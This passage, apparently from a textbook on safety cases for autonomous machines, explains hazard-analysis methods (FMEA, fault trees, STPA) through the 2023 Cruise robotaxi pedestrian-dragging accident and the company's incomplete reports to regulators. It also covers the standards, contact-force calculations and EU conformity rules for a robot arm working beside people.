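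The exposure scale can give a severe hazard a low rating, or none, if the situation is thought to be rare. For example, if a car drives off with a person underneath, the injury could be fatal (S3), and a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to prevent it (C3). If the analysts think the situation very rare (E1), the sum is 7 and the hazard gets the lowest level. If they think it too far-fetched to rate (E0), it gets no level.

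In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers record how each component can fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. The worksheet supports claims such as the delivery robot's claim 2.2, that no single fault in the brake controller disables the brakes. Engineers usually consider failures one at a time, so they can miss combinations. If they list only broken parts, they will also miss a part that works as designed but produces a wrong output.

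Fault tree analysis works backward from one unwanted event to its causes. In the diagram, an AND gate means all the causes below it must occur for the event above it to happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Engineers use the finished tree, with probabilities if they have them, to support claims about how likely the unwanted event is.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed, treats accidents as failures of control. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draw a diagram showing who or what gives commands and what feedback those commands are based on. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Then they look for reasons the controller might make each of these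 errors. The resulting lists of unsafe control actions and constraints support the claim that the design keeps control even when every component is working.

### A fault tree with a shared cause

Suppose a robotaxi has two safeguards against driving off with someone underneath. The first detects which side of the car was hit in a collision and keeps the car stopped if it was the front. The second checks for people under or against the car. The car drives off only if both fail. The numbers below are invented and apply to collisions in which the car has just run over a person.

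- The car drives off with a person underneath (AND)
  - The detector puts the impact on the wrong side (OR): 0.03
    - The person is too low and too close for the sensors to follow: 0.02
    - An impact sensor is faulty: 0.01
  - The check for people misses the person (OR): 0.05
    - The person is too low and too close for the sensors to follow: 0.02
    - The software fails to recognise a partly visible body: 0.03

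When the input probabilities are small, the probability at an OR gate is approximately their sum. The probability at an AND gate is the product of its input probabilities, but only if the inputs are independent. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.05 gives a run-over probability of 0.0015, or about 1 in 667.

That answer is wrong because the same cause appears in both branches. If L is this shared cause, F the faulty impact sensor and R the recognition failure, the car drives off when (L or F) and (L or R), which simplifies to L or (F and R). The probability is therefore about 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0203, or one in 49, more than thirteen times the first figure. Because L alone defeats both safeguards, adding the second one reduces the probability by only about a third, from 0.03.

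If an analyst gives a shared cause a different name in each branch of a fault tree, the system will look safer than it is. Engineers therefore search the finished tree for anything that two branches have in common, such as a sensor, power supply, map or piece of software.

### The accident

The fullest account of the accident is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for Cruise and General Motors, and the engineering firm Exponent supplied a technical annex. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines in the two documents. Koopman is a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and had no outside funding for the paper.

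At 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi, carrying no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. The light turned green and both cars drove through the junction towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side. Times in the table are relative to the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian steps onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph (9 km/h) |
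| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph (22 km/h) |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocks her way | 15 mph (24 km/h) |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph (29 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph (30 km/h) |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph (31 km/h) |
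| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 3.8 | Traction control cuts in because her body is resisting the car's motion | |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a fault response, and the car begins to stop | |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

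The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact, when the robotaxi was 6.55 metres from the pedestrian, would have prevented any contact. Stopping from 18.4 mph in that distance takes a deceleration of 0.53 g, or about 0.7 g assuming the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. Good tyres can manage either on a dry road. But she landed in the lane at the moment the command was needed, so the software would have had no time to detect her.

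At −4.8 seconds, the paths the robotaxi's software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision, but the software compared each path only with the robotaxi's own. According to Exponent's summary, the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid hitting the pedestrian even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when the robotaxi could have braked in time. The summary also has the Nissan's brake lights coming on 0.1 seconds after it hit her, but the detailed timeline has them coming on about 1.7 seconds later, 0.1 seconds after she came off the car.

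Koopman adds that the robotaxi gained 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

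### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's collision detector located an impact using the tracks of nearby objects from just before the impact. The pedestrian was so low and so close that the car's own body hid most of her from its lidars (laser scanners), which detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The detector therefore recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the software ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane.

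The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not classify its position as a valid place to stop. After a first stop of a twentieth of a second, the car drove on to find another place.

The dragging ended when a safeguard meant for vehicle malfunctions stopped the car, because the software had detected the left rear wheel turning at a different speed from the others. Without that stop, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to pull over.

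Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Cruise's technicians had cleaned the sensors and confirmed a camera's calibration that morning. Neither an FMEA limited to broken parts nor a hazard analysis limited to malfunctions would have listed any of the causes. The applicable standard is ISO 21448, which covers systems that cause harm without breaking. The robotaxi also had the same weakness as the invented fault tree, because poor tracking of one person near the bumper delayed the braking before the impact and caused an error in the collision detector after it.

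### STPA applied to the pull-over

The hazard is that the car moves while a person is under it or caught on it. The controller for the pull-over is the driving software, which gets feedback from the collision detector, the object tracks, the map, the cameras and the wheels. Remote assistants in Arizona could see and hear what was happening once they had connected, but the car did not need their permission to move.

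| How the command could be unsafe | Example for a pull-over after a collision | What happened on 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not give it | After a minor scrape, the car stays in a live lane, where another vehicle hits it or it blocks an ambulance | Did not arise |
| The software gives it | The car pulls over with a person underneath | The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet |
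| The software gives it too early | The car moves before anyone has checked around and under it | The car moved after 0.05 seconds; the assistants connected while it was moving |
| The manoeuvre continues too long | The car keeps going although something is holding back its wheels | The car took 5 seconds to come to rest after traction control cut in |

The analysts then ask why the software might give the command with a person underneath the car. It may have misjudged the side of the impact or the lane position, or lost track of a pedestrian who was there a second earlier. It may have no sensor that covers the space under the car, or it may receive an image of the person but fail to interpret it. On 2 October the left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

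After contact with anything that might be a person, the car should therefore stay still until a sensor or a remote operator has positively confirmed that nobody is underneath. Cruise could have applied this constraint without the car recognising the pedestrian, because its collision detector already treated every object as a possible person unless it was a vehicle or something large. A safety case would state the constraint as a claim, with evidence including tests with dummies under and against the car and measurements of how quickly a remote operator can respond.

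The first row of the table shows a drawback of the rule. Cruise's cars had already drawn public criticism for blocking streets and obstructing emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this pressure favoured a design that cleared the road quickly. He still thinks a short wait for a remote assistant is justified. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a follow-up paper, makes the same recommendation and also recommends keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is still developing.

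The goal of Cruise's pull-over was a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop of this kind. The term may have been misleading because, as Koopman points out, its definition does not require the risk to be minimal.

### Should an earlier analysis have found the hazard?

Some of Cruise's staff thought it unreasonable to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, called the accident an "edge case". These views had some basis, because another driver had to hit a pedestrian and throw her into the next lane, she had to land with one leg raised, and the map had to be wrong at that spot. An STPA table is also easy to fill in once analysts know what went wrong. Analysts would have to write hundreds of rows for a whole robotaxi, many of them about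 dangers that never materialise, and somebody would have to decide which ones justify a redesign.

The counterargument is that nobody needed to foresee the Nissan's involvement to identify the hazard. A person can also end up under a car after a fall, a bicycle crash or an ordinary frontal collision, and moving the car is just as dangerous in those cases. Cruise's engineers had evidently thought about this, since the software was supposed to keep the car stationary after a frontal impact with a person. They still needed to ask what would happen if the detector got the side of the impact wrong. Analysts routinely ask this kind of question in STPA, and also in an FMEA that counts wrong outputs as failures. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical analysis.

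The second answer is better for the dragging. It is less clear which answer is better for the first impact, because preventing it would have required the software to predict a collision between two other road users, or at least to slow down after seeing one.

All this assumes that Cruise's analysts missed the hazard, and nobody outside the company can confirm that. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on where a car may pull over, but Cruise blacked out most of that passage before publication. Both firms excluded Cruise's wider safety processes from their reviews. The analysts may never have listed the hazard, which would call for a better method. Or they may have listed it and a manager accepted the risk or gave it a low exposure rating, which would call for better decisions. When the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later suspended Cruise's permit, it asked the company to show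 what it had changed in its hazard analysis for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

### How often would it happen again?

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023 and wrote an update that would have kept the car still after the collision. The defective version dated from October 2021. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The text in the official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), ends just before this estimate and refers to the attachment.

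Cruise had one such accident in just over five million miles, which makes the range look optimistic, though a single event is too little to estimate a rate precisely. If the true rate were one in 10 million miles, a fleet would have a 39% chance of at least one such accident in its first five million miles, and at one in 100 million the chance would be 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, Cruise's record is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million.

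Cruise based its estimate on old driving data and simulations that it did not publish, so outsiders cannot check how it arrived at the range. The range's practical meaning depends on the size of the fleet, and a board might treat its two ends very differently. If each of 950 cars drove 100 miles a day (an assumed figure), the fleet would cover 10 million miles in three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years.

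Vogt and his chief operating officer had faced a similar decision on 3 October, when the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The two executives decided that the data did not justify grounding it, and Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for another three weeks.

### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 on the morning after the accident, an engineering director told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew this before the day's meetings with officials began. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video that showed the dragging and wait for questions.

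| Audience | What Cruise disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | A briefing on 3 October at which the video kept freezing; the full video that afternoon | Any mention of the dragging in the briefing or in the first two written reports |
| California DMV, which permits driverless operation | A briefing on 3 October; the full video ten days later | Any mention of the dragging in the briefing; the two sides disagree about which video Cruise played |
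| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video on 3 October, played several times without trouble | Nothing, once the officials had noticed the movement and asked |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which permits paid rides | A phone call on 3 October; a written answer and the full video on 19 October | The dragging, in both the call and the written answer |
| News media | A video that ended at the impact | The dragging; staff told reporters that the car had stopped immediately |

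The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. By then NHTSA had opened a wider investigation that also covered public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crossings. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a written report to NHTSA until 3 November. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left the company, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.

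Cruise received three financial penalties totaling about $2.1 million. In a consent order, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for the charge, agreed to a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The state utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

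The admission is hard to reconcile with the company's own investigation, because the charge Cruise accepted includes intent. Earlier, in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and failing internet connections. Its strongest argument was that Cruise sent one regulator the full video on the same day it was supposedly hiding the facts from another. Cruise also told NHTSA that it had reviewed its reports reasonably and in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

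### Evidence that only its owner can see

Nearly everything known about the accident comes from Cruise's recordings, documents and staff. This evidence still has some value, because Cruise paid for an unflattering report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published it. But Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that it quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Exponent also relied on Cruise's data and could not guarantee that the data were complete. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

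The accident shows why a safety case needs to separate the recording of an event from the owner's account of it. NHTSA discovered the omission, which Cruise's written reports did not reveal, by watching a video it had requested. City officials could have discovered it too if their video had played properly. An assessor who receives only a summary, like NHTSA's staff at the end of their briefing, cannot know which question to ask. The assessor can request the original logs, a record of who received them and when, and the unredacted hazard analysis, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. NHTSA's consent order partly addresses the problem by requiring Cruise to report its mileage, major software updates and the measures by which it judges its own safety, but Cruise still compiles those reports.

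Some evidence is also lost if nobody collects it in time. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote assistants saw that evening. According to notes from an internal Cruise interview, one assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV", but Exponent's reconstruction has her lying face down on the road before the robotaxi reached her. Another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two assistants only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview, and the other did not reply.

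## Standards compliance and acceptance tests: a robot arm that works beside people

The standards for industrial robots limit the force with which a robot arm may contact a person working beside it. Cruise's engineers had no such published limit for a robotaxi. Engineers can therefore show more with a test report for a robot arm than for most autonomous machines, provided they have applied the correct limit for each kind of contact.

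Suppose a pump factory hires an integrator, a firm that builds robot installations from bought parts. The integrator sets up an arm that lifts metal housings from a rack and lowers them onto a bench, where an assembler bolts on the covers. No fence separates the arm from the assembler. The arm's moving parts weigh 20 kg, and its gripper and one housing together add 2 kg. The integrator's file for the installation contains a risk assessment, a list of protective measures, the performance levels of the safety functions, a validation report and a declaration of conformity.

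### The standards for the arm and the cell

ISO 10218-1 is for the arm's manufacturer and ISO 10218-2 is for the integrator, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. ISO published new editions of both in 2025. Rocking Robots reports that Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

Some of the new material comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people. Part 1 now contains its safety requirements for the robot, as The Robot Report notes, and Part 2 contains its limits on contact force. ISO (2025) still lists the specification as a complement to the new editions, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* predicts that it will eventually become a separate standard.

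The 2025 editions no longer use the term "collaborative robot". According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, they refer instead to a collaborative application, meaning one "that contains one or more collaborative tasks". The change matters because the same arm can hold a sponge in one factory and a knife in the next, so a brochure that calls the arm collaborative doesn't support any claim about the pump cell.

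Part 2 also excludes installations that the public or non-working adults can access, so a café could not rely on it for an arm that serves coffee across the counter.

### Risk assessment and protective measures

The integrator starts by listing the ways each task could hurt someone, using methods like those in the previous section. The list has to cover cleaning, clearing a jam and foreseeable misuse, such as reaching under the gripper to straighten a crooked housing. The gripper could then come down on the assembler's hand and trap it against the bench. The arm could also swing into the assembler's chest, or hit the head of someone bending over the rack.

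The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to deal with such hazards first through design changes, then with protective devices, and finally by informing users about the risks that remain. In the pump cell, the integrator rounds off the gripper's edges, moves the rack so that the arm stays below head height, and chooses a gripper that keeps its hold if the power fails. The integrator may not substitute a warning sign for any of these changes, even though a sign would be cheaper.

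Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an arm with permanently limited speed and force is safer but gets less work done. One alternative to designing out the hazard this way is a device that slows the arm only when somebody is near. This would avoid some of the lost work, but safety would then depend on the device.

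The integrator must also decide whether the arm may touch the assembler at all. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the four modes of shared work in the older specification:

- Safety-rated monitored stop: the arm stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- Hand guiding: a person steers the arm by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring: the arm slows or stops to keep its distance from people.
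- Power and force limiting: the arm may touch a person, but only within limits on force and pressure.

The integrator chooses power and force limiting because keeping a distance would not work well here. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner and the arm together need half a second to stop the arm, the arm must start stopping when a person is still 0.8 metres away, and farther once the engineer adds margins for measurement error and reach. The assembler stands closer than that all day, so the arm would hardly ever move.

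### What a performance level covers

Force limiting depends on safety functions, the parts of the control system that keep speed, force and position within bounds. The 2025 edition of Part 1 requires more than twenty of them, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*. The file states a performance level for each one, from a (the lowest) to e. The levels come from ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, and each corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

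At level d, the rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours. A cell that runs 2,000 hours a year at exactly that rate would average one dangerous failure every 500 years, and a thousand such cells would average two a year. Level b allows a rate ten times as high. A dangerous failure here means the loss of a safety function, such as a speed limiter that stops working, and most such losses would injure nobody unless a person were in the way.

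The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that very weak robots belong to Class I and usually need only level b, while the great majority belong to Class II and must meet stricter requirements. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 includes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. The arm in the pump cell has 20 kg of moving parts, so it is unlikely to count as very weak.

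A high performance level does not show that the engineers chose the right limit. A speed limiter at performance level d would hold the arm to 1.35 metres per second very reliably, even if the assembler's hand could tolerate only 0.30.

### Calculating the permissible speed

Both of those speeds come from the same formula. The difference between them depends on whether the hand can move out of the way.

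A contact is transient if the arm strikes a body part that is free to recoil, and quasi-static if the arm clamps the body part against something solid. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the ISO/TS 15066 limits for the back of the hand as 280 newtons in the first half second and 140 newtons after that. The lower limit is about the weight of 14 kg.

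To turn a force limit into a speed limit, ISO/TS 15066 uses a model with two bodies and a spring. As *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains, the model treats the body part as a linear spring and assumes that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it. The derivation takes three steps:

1. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has absorbed the energy F² / 2k.
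2. A robot of effective mass m_R and a body part of mass m_H that meet at speed v bring the energy ½μv² to the collision. Here μ is their combined effective mass, m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit: v = F / √(μk).

The specification takes the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of the load. For the arm in the pump cell, that is 10 + 2 = 12 kg. ISO/TS 15066 gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. For a chest, the values are 40 kg and 25 newtons per millimetre. The calculation uses stiffness in newtons per metre, so 75 becomes 75,000.

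| Contact | Force limit | Combined mass μ | Stiffness k | Permissible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 75 N/mm | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 9.23 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.58 m/s |
| Forehead | 130 N | 3.22 kg | 150 N/mm | 0.19 m/s |
| Hand held against the bench | 280 N | 12 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.30 m/s |

The arm is allowed to hit a hand more than twice as fast as a chest because the hand is so light that the arm knocks it aside, and only a little energy goes into squeezing it. Doubling the arm's effective mass to 24 kg would reduce the permissible speed by about 1% for the hand and by more than a fifth for the chest. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* lists a lower force limit and a very high stiffness for the forehead, so the integrator was right to move the rack.

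In the pump cell, though, the hand most at risk lies on the bench under a descending gripper. It cannot recoil, so the combined mass is the arm's full 12 kg and the permissible speed falls to 0.30 metres per second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* gives similar limits for the back of the hand: 0.26 metres per second for the UR10e and 0.32 for the KUKA iiwa, both common arms. Calculating the combined masses from these speeds and the hand's stiffness gives about 15 and 10 kg, which suggests that the researchers also treated the hand as fixed.

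If an integrator used the figure for a free hand, the arithmetic could all be correct and the arm would still come down more than four times too fast. The integrator also has a commercial reason to prefer that figure, because the arm lowers a housing thousands of times a week, and the last 15 centimetres take 0.6 seconds at 0.25 metres per second but 0.1 seconds at 1.35 metres per second.

The formula also applies only to the initial impact. An engineer has to measure whether the arm still presses with more than 140 newtons after half a second, because that depends on how quickly its controller detects the contact and stops or backs away.

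### Measuring force and pressure

The integrator chooses speeds of 0.5 metres per second for the sideways swing and 0.25 for the descent, at which the formula predicts peak forces of 240 and 237 newtons. The acceptance test then checks the contacts that the risk assessment identified.

A technician fixes a measuring device at each contact point, where the body part would be. The device has a force sensor behind a spring whose stiffness matches that of the body part, and a soft pad in front to imitate flesh. The arm runs its real programme, with the real gripper and load, and strikes the device. The technician compares the peak force in the first half second with the transient limit and the remaining force with the quasi-static limit. A pressure-sensitive film on the pad records how the force spreads, because an arm can meet the force limit and still exceed the pressure limit. A force of 140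 newtons applied through a rubber pad of 4 square centimetres produces 35 newtons per square centimetre, while the same force applied through a metal corner of half a square centimetre produces 280.

The force of a collision depends on where in the workspace it happens. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) measured the force of a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa moving down onto a measuring device at various distances and heights, and found that it varied by more than 100% within the workspace. The ISO/TS 15066 formula, which uses one effective mass for the whole arm, overestimated some of the forces and underestimated others. An overestimate slows production, and an underestimate could lead to the assembler being injured. If the technician measures the descent at the near edge of the bench, the result may not hold at the far edge.

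In the same measurements, the UR10e never clamped the device, even when it struck from directly above, because the force dropped after the impact. The clamping limit may therefore matter less for one arm than for another on the same bench, and an integrator can find out whether it does only by recording the force over time.

The other reason is that repeated impacts give different readings. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 metres per second, recorded on a certified device, with an average force of 98 newtons and a spread of 44. It concludes that its method is safe because the average is below the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons. The average doesn't support that conclusion, because if the spread is a standard deviation and the readings form a rough bell curve, about one impact in six exceeded the limit. A person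 who reaches under the gripper could get one of those harder impacts, so an acceptance criterion should apply to the highest reading at each point and state the number of repetitions.

Free contacts are harder to test because a device bolted to the bench, like a trapped hand, can't move away when struck. The same researchers had the arm strike a hanging object and calculated the force from how far the object swung. The result depends on how long the contact is assumed to last, and they acknowledge that the method underestimates the real force. For the swing towards the assembler's chest, the integrator could test against a fixed device and accept a stricter result, or rely on the formula with a generous margin.

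The validation report for the cell contains these measurements and checks that the emergency stop works and the safety settings match the design. As with the delivery robot's braking test, it has to include the software version and settings. It should also identify the gripper, because a harder or sharper one changes the pressures.

### What the declaration of conformity proves

The last and shortest document in the file is the EU declaration of conformity. The integrator signs it as manufacturer of the complete cell and attaches the CE mark. In European law, a robot arm sold by itself is "partly completed machinery" because it cannot yet perform a specific task. Its maker instead supplies a declaration of incorporation, which states that nobody may put the arm into service until the final machine has been declared to conform.

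In a safety case, the declaration is a claim. It names the machine, the law and the standards applied, but contains no measurements. For an ordinary robot cell, no outside body has to check it, because the European Union lets the manufacturer assess the machine and declare conformity "on its sole responsibility". The signature is still some evidence, because it makes one company legally answerable, but the grounds for believing the declaration are in the rest of the file.

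Standards make the declaration easier to defend through a rule called presumption of conformity. If a machine complies with a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Using these standards is voluntary, but Intertek (2026), a testing company, calls them the clearest and most defensible basis for showing compliance, and few integrators would want to work out their own case for every requirement.

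The presumption of conformity applies only to the hazards the standard covers. ISO 10218-2 does not cover noise, for example, so complying with it creates no presumption about noise. A UK government notice (2026) on the UK's machinery rules states that a standard of basic principles, such as ISO 12100 on risk assessment, does not give a full presumption of conformity on its own.

According to a Commission decision reproduced by Certifico, the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec have revised the 2011 editions of ISO 10218, which the Commission had listed under the previous machinery law. A new ISO edition does not carry a legal presumption until the Commission lists its European version, so the integrator has to check which edition is listed and under which law.

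If a national authority finds that a machine meets every legal requirement but still presents a risk, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires the authority to make the company remove the risk, withdraw the machine or recall it. Presumption of conformity is therefore best understood as a rule about the burden of proof.

### The technical file

The Machinery Regulation replaces Directive 2006/42/EC on 20 January 2027. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked to delay the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027. The Regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, where in August 2026 the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date.

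The manufacturer must keep a technical file for at least ten years and show it to authorities on a reasoned request. For the pump cell, the main contents would be these:

| What the Regulation requires | What the integrator files |
|---|---|
| Description and intended use | Handing pump housings to one trained assembler |
| Risk assessment, with each applicable legal requirement, the measure that meets it and the remaining risk | Trapped hand: descent limited to 0.25 m/s; bruising still possible |
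| Standards applied, and which parts if only some | ISO 10218-2, ISO 13849-1 |
| Other specifications used where no harmonised standard applies | None, unless the cell has unusual equipment |
| Calculations, test reports and inspections | Speed calculation, performance levels, force and pressure measurements |
| Instructions and suppliers' declarations | Operating manual; the arm's declaration of incorporation |
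| Safety software code or logic, if an authority needs it to check compliance | The programme that limits speed and force |
| For autonomous or sensor-fed machines whose safety depends on sensor data: the system's capabilities, limits, data, development and testing | Needed if the integrator adds a camera that detects people |

The second row links each requirement to a measure and a remaining risk. But the file, like the delivery company's folder, does not have to explain why the measures together make the cell acceptably safe. That is tolerable for a familiar cell, since the committee that wrote the standard had similar cells in mind. Adler and Klaes point out that it becomes a problem when the machine does not fit one of the committee's assumptions, such as that safety functions are simple.

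The file can also become invalid after delivery. If the factory replaces the rubber gripper with a deburring blade, it creates a hazard the integrator never assessed. If the blade needs a guard that requires changes to the safety control system, this legally counts as a substantial modification. The factory then becomes the manufacturer of the modified cell and must carry out its own assessment and sign its own declaration.

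### Safety functions that learn

Suppose the integrator wants the arm to run fast when the assembler's hands are away from the bench, and installs a camera with a neural network that detects hands. The network performs a safety function, because if it misses a hand, the arm will come down too fast.

Standards for control systems are poorly suited to such a network. Adler and Klaes note that functional safety standards prescribe development measures for each required integrity level, and that these measures suit software written line by line. They add that a function at the strictest integrity level may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, while image classifiers commonly err between once in 10 and once in 1,000.

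The comparison is somewhat unfair because robot cells rarely need the strictest level. At the second lowest of the four levels, the target failure probability is only between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, which good classifiers could reach in principle. But Adler and Klaes point out that the standards apply those probabilities only to random hardware faults and set no measurable target for software. An integrator who knew a classifier's error rate would therefore have no official target to compare it with.

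The Machinery Regulation deals with part of this problem by requiring outside scrutiny. If a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning, the manufacturer may not assess it alone, even if it has followed every available standard. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must examine the design, verify the individual machine or approve the manufacturer's quality system. A design certificate lasts at most five years, and changes that could affect conformity need further approval.

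The requirements for the machine are also stricter. The risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and prevent changes during learning that could create a danger. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, which would give investigators information they often lack after an accident.

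The text's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", which leaves open whether the term covers a network that stops learning before delivery. A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. The hand detector in the pump cell, like SMIRK's pedestrian detector, would learn before delivery and then stay fixed, so a literal reading would exclude it. But if the rule is meant to address behaviour that nobody wrote down and nobody can fully inspect, a fixed network raises the same concern.

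A second EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the earlier rules, a machine with a high-risk AI safety function would have faced two sets of technical requirements, one from the machinery rules and one from the EU's AI Act. The Omnibus instead requires the Commission to write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers may gain a presumption of conformity by using harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

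EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that how much this will matter depends on details the Commission has yet to write, and that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Regulation. In a memorandum attached to the Department for the Economy's assessment, the UK government says it expects few machines to qualify as high-risk for now. AI that only makes a machine faster or more convenient does not qualify it as high-risk.

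### Robots that no standard fits

The acceptance test described above works less well for a mobile manipulator, which is an arm on a wheeled base. A technician can measure a fixed arm at a dozen contact points because its surroundings stay the same, but a mobile arm can trap a hand against any shelf, wall or door frame in the building. The base's speed also adds to the arm's. If the base drives at 0.4 metres per second while the arm swings forward at 0.5, the gripper approaches a bystander's chest at 0.9, well above the 0.58 calculated for the arm alone.

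ISO 10218 covers the arm and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses, but compliance with both is little evidence that an arm mounted on a truck is safe. The American standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots that carry arms. In Europe, a manufacturer could cite it in the technical file among the "other technical specifications", but it would not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

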